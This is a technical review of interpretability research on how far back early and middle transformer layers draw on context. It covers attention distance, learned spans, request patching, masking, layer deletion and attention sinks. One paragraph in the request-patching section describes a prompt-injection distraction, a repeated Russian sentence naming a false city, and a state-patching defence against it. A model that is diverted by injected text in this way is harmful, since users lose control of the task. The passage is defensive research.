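Word swaps avoid some side effects of truncation, since the passage keeps its beginning and nearly its full length. But they underestimate the influence of information that many words share. Replacing "statistics" with "history" leaves "department" and "annual dinner" in place, and in a longer passage about statisticians, dozens of other words would still indicate the topic. An early layer's output could therefore depend strongly on the topic but change little after any single swap. Swaps also measure total influence, without separating a head's direct attention to the changed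 word from effects that reach it through words in between.

### A preference for recent words that grows with depth

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, report an apparently opposite pattern. They slid a ten-word window over eight texts and used conductance, a gradient-based method, to estimate how much each position contributes to the next-token prediction through each layer. In GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B, the most recent positions became more important with depth. In the last layer, only the final position had any importance.

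The result for the last layer follows from the architecture, because the model reads its prediction from the final position alone. Rahimi and colleagues argue that the general trend arises because recent positions have already taken in the earlier text by the later layers, so the model can rely on the states there. Their formula adds up contributions over all the neurons in a layer. If those neurons make up the whole residual stream, the chain rule gives the same total for a given input word in every layer. This suggests that the layers differ in where the useful states are, not in which words the information came from.

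If a state at "Jordan" contained information from the whole dinner sentence, it would count as recent by this method and far-reaching by the word-swap method, so the two trends are compatible. Also, a ten-word window covers only the range that early layers can already use under the local-processing hypothesis.

### How far heads attend

Attention weights give a simpler estimate. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, calculated the average distance for each head in GPT-2 Small,

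$$\bar D = \frac{\sum_{t}\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\,(t-s)}{\sum_{t}\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}},$$

over 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They left out attention to the first token of each sentence, a resting position that received 57 per cent of all attention.

The average distance was longest in the deepest layers and shortest in layers 2 to 4, counting from 0. It was longer in layers 0 and 1, even though these are the layers the hypothesis is about. Vig and Belinkov suggest that this is because many heads there spread their attention widely. In a 28-token sentence, a head that attended equally to every available token would have an average distance of about 7 tokens. A few such heads can raise a layer's average even if the others attend only to neighbours.

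Distances varied greatly between heads, with a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens, so a layer's average describes few of its heads well. A head in layer 5 that attends to earlier occurrences of a repeated phrase had the longest average distance, 14.2 tokens. Its attention was among the most concentrated in the model, so a head can attend far back without spreading its attention widely. Across all heads, distance and spread were moderately correlated (0.61).

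The sentences averaged 27.7 tokens and the model processed each one separately, so the results only compare short distances with moderate ones. They don't show how much any layer would attend to text hundreds of tokens back.

### Spans that a model learns

Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, let each head learn during training how far back it could attend. They multiplied its attention weights, before rescaling them to add up to one, by a mask that depends on the distance $x$,

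$$m_z(x) = \min\left[\max\left[\frac{R + z - x}{R},\, 0\right],\, 1\right],$$

with $R = 32$. The head attends fully up to distance $z$, and its attention then tapers to nothing over the next 32 steps. The model learns $z$ along with its other parameters but pays a penalty proportional to it, so a head gains from a longer span only if the span improves prediction enough.

The models read individual characters. In a 12-layer model with a span limit of 4,096 characters, all heads in the lowest five layers kept the shortest possible span, 32 characters, or roughly six words. A few heads in higher layers had spans of several thousand characters. Higher layers generally had longer spans, but the increase was not steady from layer to layer.

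The models predicted well despite their short spans. With a limit of 8,192 characters, a 12-layer model had an average span of 314 and scored 1.11 bits per character on the text8 test set, compared with 1.18 for a standard transformer of the same depth with a fixed span of 512. This is stronger evidence than an attention average, because the masked heads could not read anything beyond their spans.

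The penalty favours short spans, though, and every head began training at the shortest one. The lowest layers may therefore have had some use for distant text, but too little to outweigh the penalty. Reach also adds up across layers, so five layers that each look back up to 31 characters can together cover 155 characters, well over twenty words. Five of 12 layers is also 42 per cent of the depth, far more than the hypothesis counts as early. A model that reads characters has to assemble every word from its letters, which may explain why so many of its layers are short-range.

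A different task can reverse the pattern. *Adaptive Transformers in RL* (2020) used the same method in a three-layer model for reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards. The researchers expected longer spans in the higher layers, as in language models. With the penalty they finally used, the longest spans were 33 steps in the first layer and 2 in each of the others. The order found in language models is therefore probably due in part to language.

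### Broad attention in early layers

Research on saving memory seems to conflict with the idea that early layers attend locally. The cache of keys and values becomes very large for long texts, so engineers look for entries to discard. *PyramidKV* (2024) reports that attention is spread over many tokens in lower layers and concentrated on a few in higher ones, so it gives lower layers a larger share of the cache.

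Part of the conflict comes from the difference between spread and distance. A head that divides its attention evenly among the ten nearest tokens has dense attention but a short reach. A head deep in the model may be sparse because it picks out one name 500 tokens back. But this doesn't fully explain the conflict, because some early heads attend across the whole text. Vig and Belinkov show one in layer 0 of GPT-2 that attends roughly evenly to all previous tokens.

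Such a head may still carry little information about any of them. Write the value vector of each token as $v_s = m + \tau + \varepsilon_s$, where $m$ is the average over all texts, $\tau$ is what the tokens of this text have in common, and $\varepsilon_s$ is specific to one token. If the specific parts are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared difference between the head's output and $m$ is

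$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_s \alpha_s v_s - m \Big\rVert^2 = \lVert \tau \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_s \alpha_s^2.$$

The last term depends on the squares of the weights, so spreading attention thinly makes it small. Suppose a head gives half its attention to the previous token and spreads the other half evenly over 1,000 earlier ones. The previous token contributes $0.25\,\sigma^2$, and the 1,000 others together contribute $0.00025\,\sigma^2$. The distant tokens get half the attention but supply only about a thousandth of the token-specific variance. *PyramidKV* describes the lower layers as places where "each KV state contains less information".

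The shared part $\tau$ does survive the averaging. It can include the language or topic of a text, so broad early attention may give a layer a summary of distant text even when it loses the individual words. The equation therefore reconciles *PyramidKV* with a weak version of the hypothesis, in which early layers get specific content from nearby text and at most a summary of text further back, but not with the claim that early layers ignore distant text.

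The length of the value vectors matters too. A fairer average distance would weight each position by the length of what the head copies from it,

$$\bar D_v(t) = \frac{\sum_s \alpha_{t,s}\,\lVert W_O v_s \rVert\,(t-s)}{\sum_s \alpha_{t,s}\,\lVert W_O v_s \rVert}.$$

Suppose a head gives 60 per cent of its attention to a resting position 20 tokens back and 40 per cent to the previous token. The average distance weighted by attention alone is 12.4 tokens. If the vector it copies from the resting position is 19.4 times shorter, the ratio that Kamoda and colleagues cite for value vectors in GPT-2 Medium, then weighting by vector length as well reduces the average to 2.4 tokens. This second average still ignores cancellation between many small vectors that point in different directions, so it would overstate the reach of a diffuse head.

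Dense attention also does not prove that early layers need a large cache. If a head only averages over the text, a random sample of tokens gives nearly the same average. Testing what the lower layers need would require keeping the total cache size fixed and varying how it is divided among the layers. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) tested PyramidKV, which gives lower layers a larger share of the cache, on grade-school mathematics problems with several cache sizes. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 3 per cent with 128 tokens to 79 per cent with 512. These results show that the total size matters, but not whether the lower layers needed their larger share.

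### Evidence from brains and recurrent networks

Brain studies found that regions close to the senses respond mostly to recent input, while higher-order regions respond to longer stretches of context. Researchers have since used brain recordings to compare the layers of language models. In *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) recorded electrical activity at one person's scalp during about 250,000 word presentations. For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a decoder to match half a second of the recording with the layer's state for the word on the screen.

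When the decoder had to choose among words from the same passage, it beat chance by 10.1 percentage points with the input embeddings as targets and by 11.8 points with layer 1, then declined to 7.6 points above chance at the last layer. To measure how well the decoder tracked the passage, Marquardt and colleagues replaced its prediction for each word with its prediction for another word from the same stretch of reading. The remaining accuracy rose from 1.0 point at the embeddings to 7.2 points in the deep layers.

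These results fit a gradual shift from information about the word to information about the passage, but they come from a single reader and cover only information shared by the recordings and the model's states. One result also suggests that context enters very early. When the decoder could also use the recordings for preceding words, accuracy on candidates from mixed passages rose from 11.0 points above chance at the embeddings to 33.4 at layer 1. A few neighbouring words might account for much of that increase.

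Recurrent networks show a similar order without using attention. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) studied LSTMs, which carry a running state from one word to the next. They presented the second half of long sentences from *Anna Karenina* after either its real beginning or unrelated text, and measured how quickly the network's states in the two cases became alike. The upper of two layers took longer, so it retained the earlier text for longer. Even in the upper layer, about 70 per cent of the measurable units had a timescale under 3 words, and only 13 per cent had one over 7. The result makes the order less surprising in a transformer, but it is weak evidence of how far a transformer's first layers look, because a transformer can fetch distant text directly instead of carrying it forward word by word.

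### What each method can miss

| Method | Quantity measured | Result | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*) | Variety of states at each token position | Levels off sooner in shallow layers | Broad averaging can look like a short window |
| Word swaps (Skrill and Norman-Haignere) | Change in a unit after one word changes | Windows lengthen with depth and begin to follow sentences | Topic and other information shared by many words |
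| Conductance (Rahimi and colleagues) | Importance of each position for the prediction, by layer | Recent positions matter more with depth | Earlier text already contained in recent states |
| Attention distance (Vig and Belinkov) | Average distance, weighted by attention | Longest in the deepest layers, shortest in layers 2 to 4 | What the heads copy, and text beyond one sentence |
| Learned spans (Sukhbaatar and colleagues) | Distance a head can use, under a penalty | Minimum span in the lowest 5 of 12 layers | Small uses of distant text, and relays through several layers |
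| Attention density (*PyramidKV*) | Number of tokens that share the attention | Dense in lower layers, sparse in higher ones | Distance, and cancellation in the average |
| Brain recordings (Marquardt and colleagues) | Match between a reader's EEG and each layer | Word decoding peaks early, and passage tracking grows with depth | Information in the model that the EEG does not reflect |
| Recurrent timescales (Chien and colleagues) | Time for states to converge after different beginnings | Upper layers retain context longer | Direct access to distant text, which LSTMs lack |

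## Interventions that show when distant context is used

Distant text can change a state without changing the model's answer. To find the layers at which it starts to affect the answer, researchers have moved states from one prompt to another, hidden part of a prompt from the later layers, and removed layers.

### An old request in a new context

Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied retrieval tasks, in which a model must find a word in the text it has just read. Each prompt combines a context, such as a short story, with a request, such as a question about where the story takes place. They built 15 tasks, including translation and computer code, so that any request in a task could go with any of its contexts. They tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and analysed the 106 model-task pairs with accuracy above 70 per cent.

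Suppose one prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, and another tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character. Variengien and Winsor would run the model on the Paris prompt but replace the state at the last token after some layer with the corresponding state from the Valencia prompt. Earlier positions keep their states from the Paris prompt, so later heads can read only the story about Bob.

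Let $R(C)$ be the answer to request $R$ in context $C$, with 1 for the Valencia prompt and 2 for the Paris prompt. In Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers, the answer depended on which layer was patched, as follows:

| Layer of the patch | Answer | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | $R_2(C_2)$ | Bob |
| Layers 15 and 16 | $R_1(C_2)$ | Paris |
| After layer 27 | $R_1(C_1)$ | Valencia |

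Neither prompt would produce "Paris" by itself. The model combined the request from one prompt with the story from the other, as accurately as it normally answers. Variengien and Winsor call this request patching. At layers 15 and 16 the state must already contain the request, but it can't contain a settled answer, or the model would have said "Valencia". So the last token receives the request first, and heads in later layers use it to look up the answer in the story.

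The effect appeared in 98 of the 106 pairs and in every model. For questions about stories, it spanned layers somewhere between 40 and 80 per cent of each model's depth. The main exception was large models on a pattern-completion task, where the request is only a few tokens to copy. Variengien and Winsor suspect that large models handle the request and the lookup in the same layers when both are this simple.

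In most prompts the question comes after the story, but request patching also worked when the question came first, and even when the researchers moved a state between prompts with different orders. Distance alone therefore does not determine when the last token takes in text. The order seems to depend on which information is needed first, since a head cannot search the story until it has something to search for. This doesn't contradict the local-processing hypothesis, because the last token takes in both the question and the story well after the early layers.

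The patches before layer 13 are harder to interpret. In one version of the task, every prompt ends with "The answer is" and a quotation mark. If early states depend mostly on recent tokens, the patch swaps two nearly identical states and has no effect. But the patch could also have no effect if the early state did contain the request from the Valencia prompt, because later heads could attend to the question in the Paris prompt again and overwrite the patched-in request.

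Intervening at the last token also doesn't show when every step of the computation happens. Accuracy on the combined answer jumped from 0 to its normal level between layers 14 and 15, but Variengien and Winsor think the model interprets the question over several earlier layers, at the question's own tokens, and that attention then copies the result to the last token.

The order is clear at the level of whole layers but not of individual heads. Some heads in Pythia 2.8B retrieved the city only if it was a particular one, such as Cusco. On average, two prompts shared only 18 per cent of the components with the largest direct effects. Controlling where the heads attend was not enough to reproduce the effect of request patching. In prompts that asked for the season, request patching raised the average probability of the character's name to 0.69. Making every head attend to the story as it would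 if the question had asked for the name instead gave a probability of only 0.14.

They also tried request patching as a defence against prompt injection, in which text inside a document diverts a model from its task. A Russian sentence naming a false city, repeated seven times, cut Pythia 12B's accuracy to 15.5 per cent. Patching in a state from a prompt without the distraction restored it to 97.5 per cent. The false city was still in the text, where later heads could read it, so the distraction must have worked mainly by changing the request before the patched layer.

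### Hiding the examples from later layers

Researchers can also leave the states alone and cut the model off from part of the text partway through. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, gave models translated examples followed by a new sentence to translate. The labels in the prompt were just "Q:" and "A:", so a model without instructions had to work out from the examples that the task was translation. From a chosen layer $\ell_0$ onwards, they added a mask to the attention scores:

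$$\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}} + m_s^{(\ell)}, \qquad m_s^{(\ell)} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } s \text{ is in the hidden text and } \ell \ge \ell_0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An attention score of minus infinity gives a position no weight. From layer $\ell_0$ on, the model can use only the information from the examples that is already in the new sentence's states.

When the mask on the examples began in the early layers, the models barely translated at all. In the middle layers, starting the mask one layer later sometimes raised the translation score by more than 20 points out of 100. Masking the examples made little difference after about layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B and after somewhere between layers 15 and 20 of 30 in BLOOM 3B. In Llama 7B, this point came at about layer 14 of 32 for translation into English and layer 18 for translation into French.

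As a control, Sia and colleagues also hid the sentence to be translated. The models then needed access to the input until much later layers, and GPT-Neo and Llama never matched their normal performance. So the models stop needing the examples, which are further back, at a layer where they still need the sentence itself.

The poor early results are evidence that the early layers have not collected enough information from the examples to translate without them. Sia and colleagues go further and infer that the examples have not influenced the choice of task at all by then, but the early layers might already encode that the text is partly in French. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that models also extract task information progressively over a range of layers in other tasks learned from examples.

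Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, used the same mask to test whether a model takes in all parts of a task at the same depth. They built 15 two-step tasks. In one, five examples pair a word with its capitalized antonym, so the right answer for "fast" is "Slow". The examples never show the intermediate answer, "slow". Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 500 prompts per task and five repetitions.

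When hiding began at a middle layer, the models often gave the answer to just one of the steps, such as "slow", but when it began later, they gave the full answer. As the starting layer moves up, accuracy on the single-step answer falls and accuracy on the full answer rises, so the two curves cross in what the researchers call an X-shape. They conclude that the model learns the two rules at different depths.

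The crossing does not quite establish this. A model normally writes a word like "slow" in lower case, so the examples have to overcome a strong tendency before it writes a capital. Information about both rules could build up over the same layers and be enough to produce the antonym before it is enough to produce the capital. Another experiment inserted average states from the two-step prompts into prompts without examples, and these states often helped with each step separately. But the researchers reported results from the best layer for each step, so the results show that the states contain both rules but don't show which came first.

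They also tested longer instructions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Each prompt set a task, such as introducing Beijing, and then listed constraints on the answer. The researchers hid only the constraints, and another model scored the answers. Scores for following a required format, such as JSON, rose sharply as the layer where hiding began moved from 17 to 20, or from 61 to 71 per cent of the depth. Scores for tone and for including required content rose more gradually.

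The model therefore has to be able to read even format instructions until well past its middle layers. Yang and colleagues note that their two-step tasks combine very different operations, which makes the X-shape easier to see, and that the constraints in the longer prompts were harder to separate. In the short tasks, the last example comes right before the query, so some of the hidden text is only a few tokens back. So the experiments show when a model stops needing its examples, but they don't compare distant text with near text.

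### The same distance at different depths

Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, gave an early indication that the depth at which the model uses distant context depends on the task. The test added noise to one word in each of about 40 prompts. Information about that word moved to the last token at around layers 10 to 15 when the model was completing memorised text, but the transfer was centred near layer 30 when it was recalling a fact.

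Dividing the prompts into finer groups showed that the depth of the transfer changed gradually. It was centred between layers 7 and 13 for strings such as ".co.uk", layers 15 and 22 for stock phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", and layers 25 and 35 for facts such as the name of the Welsh capital. The groups also differed in how confident the model's predictions were, with higher confidence for memorised text, and the factual prompts tended to have more words between the noised word and the end. A few checks suggested that this extra distance made little difference, but the sample was small.

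The noised words were mostly just a few tokens from the end. In "The capital city of Wales is called", the word "Wales" is two words before the last one, yet its information arrives only after more than half of the layers. Information from nearby text can therefore arrive late, as Geva and colleagues also found when they blocked attention to the subject in fact recall. This is compatible with the local-processing hypothesis, which is only that information from distant text arrives late, but it means that late arrival does not show that the information came from distant text.

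Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that tokens within a single answer can also need different numbers of layers. They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, to find the layer at which the model's eventual answer first ranked highly. When an answer had several tokens, as in "New York City", the first token needed the most layers, and later tokens ranked highly at much earlier layers. In this example, the two preceding words, "New York", already suggest "City".

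They also ran a patching test much like that of Variengien and Winsor. They gave Pythia 6.9B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by four examples, and replaced the state at the last token with one from a prompt about the sentiment of a review. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they patched early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones. The tuned lens indicated a similar order, with the permitted answers reaching the top ranks in the first half of the model and the choice between them coming later. The model therefore seems to determine what kind of answer the examples require before it determines the answer.

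### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues base their four proposed stages partly on a cruder intervention. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they removed one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top predictions. Changes to the early and final layers caused most of the damage, while removing or swapping middle layers did little harm. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than removing one, which suggests that some of their operations can happen in either order.

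Removing the first layer severely degraded every model's predictions, spreading probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements of attention, neurons and intermediate predictions. Feature engineering follows detokenization. In this stage, the model builds up properties such as a word's meaning in context, without getting much closer to a prediction. Prediction ensembling begins around the middle of the model. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become more common until about 85 per cent of the depth, and many of them contribute to the same prediction. In the final stage, residual sharpening, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it, and they remove unlikely candidates.

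One experiment tested whether prediction neurons work as an ensemble by training probes to judge from 24 tokens of text whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several prediction neurons did better than any one of those neurons, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. Another experiment tested the last stage of processing by running blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of the model made its predictions more certain, as expected if those layers sharpen an existing prediction.

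The stages are approximate. Lad and colleagues say that several can overlap within a layer and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The stages also come from averages over a lot of text, so they don't predict when the word "statistics" would affect the state at "Jordan".

### What damage from deletion can show

Deleting a layer removes everything it writes, wherever the information came from. So although removing early layers does the most harm, this doesn't show that they process local text. Removing an early layer that detected the topic of a whole page could do just as much harm as removing one that did local detokenization, such as joining "Liber" to "tarian".

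Much of the damage from deleting the first layer may have nothing to do with other tokens. In a Pythia model, the first MLP depends only on the current token, and later layers have learned to rely on its output, so removing it would cause serious damage even if the first layer's attention contributed nothing. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, and they point out that deleting it also gives the rest of the network inputs unlike those it was trained on. An error in an early layer also passes through many more layers than an error near the end.

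Better evidence for locality is that early attention is biased towards nearby tokens, and that the athlete circuit failed without the attention of layer 0 or layer 1.

The middle layers could also contribute a lot of distant text despite their robustness. In ordinary text, the last few words are often enough to predict the next one, so a model could lose some distant information without changing most of its top predictions. Lad and colleagues also found a similar pattern on LAMBADA, where predicting the last word of a passage requires the wider context. This suggests that several middle layers can bring in the necessary information, so removing any one of them does limited harm.

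Sia and colleagues removed all the attention from one layer at a time while a model was translating, and kept the MLPs. GPT-Neo did much worse when any single layer from around 10 to 15 lost its attention, and Llama 7B's performance dipped around layers 15 to 18. These were roughly the layers where the models identified the task from the examples in the prompt. A layer's attention can therefore be essential when the answer depends on something further back, even if it seems dispensable on ordinary text.

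A direct test of local processing would prevent only the early layers from attending to tokens more than ten places back, then compare how much predictions worsen with the effect of the same restriction in only the middle layers. The test would need to include predictions that depend on distant text, since otherwise neither restriction might have much effect.

### How sharply the stages divide

Studies of how models use their depth agree more on a change near the middle than on four separate stages. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half change the residual stream much less than those in the first half, and that the drop is especially large for attention. The paper also measured how skipping a single layer at all positions up to a chosen token affects the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect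 on these later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

The information that later tokens use from an earlier token must mostly be in that token's state by the middle of the model. Attention heads can still retrieve it in later layers, as they do in request patching, but later tokens make little use of what the upper layers add to the earlier token's state.

Another experiment, in Llama 3.1 8B, shows when the model stops fetching information from earlier tokens. The researchers replaced the state at one token with an average state and measured the effect on the answer. In arithmetic problems, all the input tokens mattered only until about the middle layers. In questions that required two linked facts, the boundary was less clear.

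Pythia 2.8B, by contrast, did not finish retrieving words from a story until about layer 27 of 32. Llama 2 70B behaved more like the newer Llama models. Request patching worked best in layers 39 to 43 of its 80, whatever the task, and the transition to a fixed answer came soon after. In translation, GPT-Neo's cutoff also came later than Llama's. Model families may therefore stop reading earlier text at different depths, but the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

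This study's evidence that the first layer mainly brings in neighbouring tokens is weaker than it may seem. The evidence is that the layer's output is nearly orthogonal to the residual stream. This indicates that the layer writes something new, but the new content could equally come from distant tokens or from the MLP's processing of the current one.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) disputes the idea that layers perform a long sequence of distinct operations. It compares the states of language models with controlled experiments and concludes that most layers work like members of an ensemble, making similar contributions whose errors average out. This fits prediction ensembling well, but leaves less room for a long stage of feature engineering in which each layer builds on the last. The claim is only about most layers, so a few at the beginning could still be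 specialised.

Researchers also disagree about whether harder problems use more of a model's depth. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the share of layers a model uses effectively stays about the same for larger models, harder tasks and models trained to reason at length. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier predictions need fewer layers. Both results can hold, because the right token may be readable early while later layers go on adjusting its probability. The layer at which an answer becomes readable is therefore a poor guide to where the model stops processing it.

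In Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction at the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the model's final predictions. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model predicts common words early because it has not yet gathered enough context. That is plausible, but their method, like the logit lens, shows only what can already be read from a state about the next token.

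Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used a similar lens to look for boundaries between phases of processing. They trained a correction for each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, identified the directions in the residual stream that each correction changed most, and measured how similar these directions were in neighbouring layers. The similarity rose, stayed nearly level and then fell. They used this pattern to divide the models into three phases, which covered on average 20, 59 and 21 per cent of the depth.

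In their account, the model collects candidates for the next token in the opening phase, narrows them down in the long middle phase, and writes out the top candidate at the end. The eventual prediction already ranked first at about 20 per cent of positions after layer 1, and at 35 per cent by the end of the opening phase. The current token and its neighbours could account for many of these early matches, so the matches don't show that layer 1 uses distant text.

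The opening phase spans about as many layers as the early stage in the local-processing hypothesis, but this is only suggestive because the method locates information about the next token without measuring how far back that information came from. The method also searches for one boundary in each half of the model, so it would divide any profile of this general shape into three phases.

Lombardo and colleagues estimate that for every ten layers added to a model, the opening phase grows by about one layer in Qwen2.5 and by two to three in OLMo2. Most of the other added layers go to the middle phase. If local processing behaves in the same way, defining the early layers as a fixed 10 to 20 per cent of the model will include too many layers when the model is very deep.

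*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* points to the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained linear maps from each layer of a shallow Qwen model to each layer of a deeper one, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. By that measure, every part of the model stretches in proportion as the model gets deeper. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a match over the whole depth of a model could easily hide a shift of two or three layers at the start.

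## Where early layers do use broader context

Because punctuation and common words often had unusually low similarity in the truncation experiment, Google DeepMind's team sorted all tokens into six categories. They then compared the states after layer 0 computed from the full text with those computed from only the last ten tokens.

| Category | What it contains | Similarity after layer 0 |
|---|---|---|
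| Alphabetic | Tokens made of letters, except the listed common words | Extremely high |
| Common words | 23 words, such as "and", "the", "they" and "its" | Noticeably lower |
| Other | Everything else | Noticeably lower |
| Full stops, commas and newlines (one category each) | The single mark | Much lower |

In the dinner sentence, "statistics", "tarian" and "Jordan" are alphabetic tokens, while "its", "on" and "and" are on the list of common words. The team made this list by hand, repeatedly looking for tokens with unusually low similarity and keeping the common words among them, so the category's low similarity is partly a result of how they chose the words. This is less of a problem for the punctuation categories, because each covers every occurrence of its mark.

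The team offer four explanations, which they call guesses. Besides the late start for word fragments and the resting positions at early full stops and newlines, they suggest that pronouns may carry information about the person or thing they refer to, and that commas may hold a summary of a clause of more than ten tokens. They didn't test any of these explanations against the six categories, although other researchers had already observed resting positions and summaries at commas. A footnote also weakens the contrast between fragments and punctuation, because the meaning of a full stop depends on its neighbours too. It means different things at the end of a sentence, in "Mr." and in "C.I.A".

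Measuring this early in the model limits the possible explanations, because first-layer heads can copy only what single-token embeddings contain. At "they", a first-layer head could copy part of someone's name but no facts about the person. At a comma, it could copy the word "hates" but not the meaning of the clause.

### Matching a token with its earlier copy

Detecting that a token has appeared before is a long-range task that needs only token embeddings, and the Google DeepMind post mentions it as a known exception. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traces how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Two duplicate-token heads, one in layer 0 and one in layer 3, attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position. Later heads use this signal to steer attention away from "John", which leaves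 "Mary" as the name to copy.

The layer 0 head makes a clear difference. Wang and colleagues kept a circuit of 26 heads and replaced the output of all other heads with averages. The score for "Mary" then exceeded the score for "John" by about 3.1. Removing both duplicate-token heads and a third head that behaves somewhat like them cut this margin to 0.60. Restoring only the duplicate-token head in layer 0 raised it to 1.90.

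In that sentence, however, the two occurrences of "John" are only six tokens apart, well within the range that the local-processing hypothesis allows. Evidence for a longer reach comes from a separate test, in which the researchers gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. The two heads ranked in the top three for attention to the copy 100 positions back. The third head, also in layer 0, did not stand out on this test. In web text it mostly attends to the current token, but it attends to an earlier copy when that token is a repeated name.

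This test measured only attention. Wang and colleagues say they did not check the weights to see whether the heads match identical tokens and copy their positions. Such a head would also add little information to the state, only that a token has occurred before and where.

In Pythia, the output of a first-layer head could not show where an earlier copy of a word was. Rotary encoding acts on queries and keys but not on values, so the head would copy the same vector from an earlier "the" as from the current one. Many earlier copies could still change the state by drawing attention away from other words. Commas and common words usually have plenty of copies more than ten tokens back, while a fragment like "tarian" usually has none. This may be why the Google DeepMind team found that truncation changed the states at commas and common words most, but that explanation is a guess.

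### When a full stop becomes a resting position

More evidence supports the idea that truncation creates resting positions. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few tokens have very large values in a few fixed dimensions. In one LLaMA2-7B example, the two largest values were about 2,600 and 1,500, while the median was 0.2. These very large values occur at the starting token and at the first full stop or newline, and later layers direct most of their attention to these tokens.

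Suppose a researcher cuts a long text down to ten tokens that end in a full stop and contain no other full stop or newline. In the full text, that full stop was perhaps the twentieth and had an ordinary state. In the shortened text it is the first, and from layer 2 onwards its state has enormous values that the original lacked. The cosine similarity between the two states would be close to zero.

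The start token that Google DeepMind's team kept in their truncated prompts doesn't necessarily prevent this. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that when a start token precedes a text beginning with "Summer" in Llama-2-7B, "Summer" loses its very high values but the first full stop keeps them.

The effect can also make truncation look harmless. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that once resting positions have formed in Llama 2 7B, their states point in almost the same direction. If a full stop is a resting position in both the full and the truncated text, its two states would therefore have a similarity near 1, whatever came before it.

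Resting positions probably don't explain the whole difference between punctuation and other tokens, because they form too late. In six Llama and Qwen models from the same study, the MLPs that create the high values sit between 6 and 19 per cent of the way up the network. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that in Llama-2 the norm of the first token and the attention it receives jump together around layer 2. But the Google DeepMind team already saw low similarity at punctuation directly after layer 0. Some preparation happens that early, though, since *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the first attention layer already separates the first token from later ones.

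Models also differ in which tokens have the very high values. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, only the starting token does. In Mixtral, Phi-2 and several others, commas and some words with little meaning also have them, including "and" and "of", both on Google DeepMind's list of common words. The explanation would cover more of the six categories if Pythia 2.8B behaved like Mixtral than if it behaved like GPT-2.

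Sun, Canziani and colleagues also explain how a full stop can become a resting position. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text. Full stops and newlines attend strongly to themselves in these layers and end up in a similar state. One MLP then amplifies that state. In each affected dimension $k$, its output is approximately

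$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^{\top} h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the normalised state, $s$ is a direction that all the affected dimensions share, and $\lambda_k$ is very large. Because of the square, a state with twice the component along $s$ produces four times the output, while most tokens have almost no component along $s$ and produce very little. This helps explain why the values appear within a single layer, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports.

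A full stop attending to itself doesn't explain why only the first one qualifies in LLaMA2-7B. By layer 2, the model must distinguish the first full stop from the second, presumably because the second attends to the first. Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in texts of 4,096 tokens, so an earlier full stop may have this effect even when it is far away. If so, early layers do use distant context here, but only to register whether a full stop has already appeared. Cosine similarity makes this small difference look like an almost complete change of state.

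The high values contain almost no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 per cent, but replacing them with their averages over many texts left accuracy unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that resting positions bias some heads towards short-range dependencies. A head that gives most of its attention to a distant start token may therefore be taking its content from the last few words.

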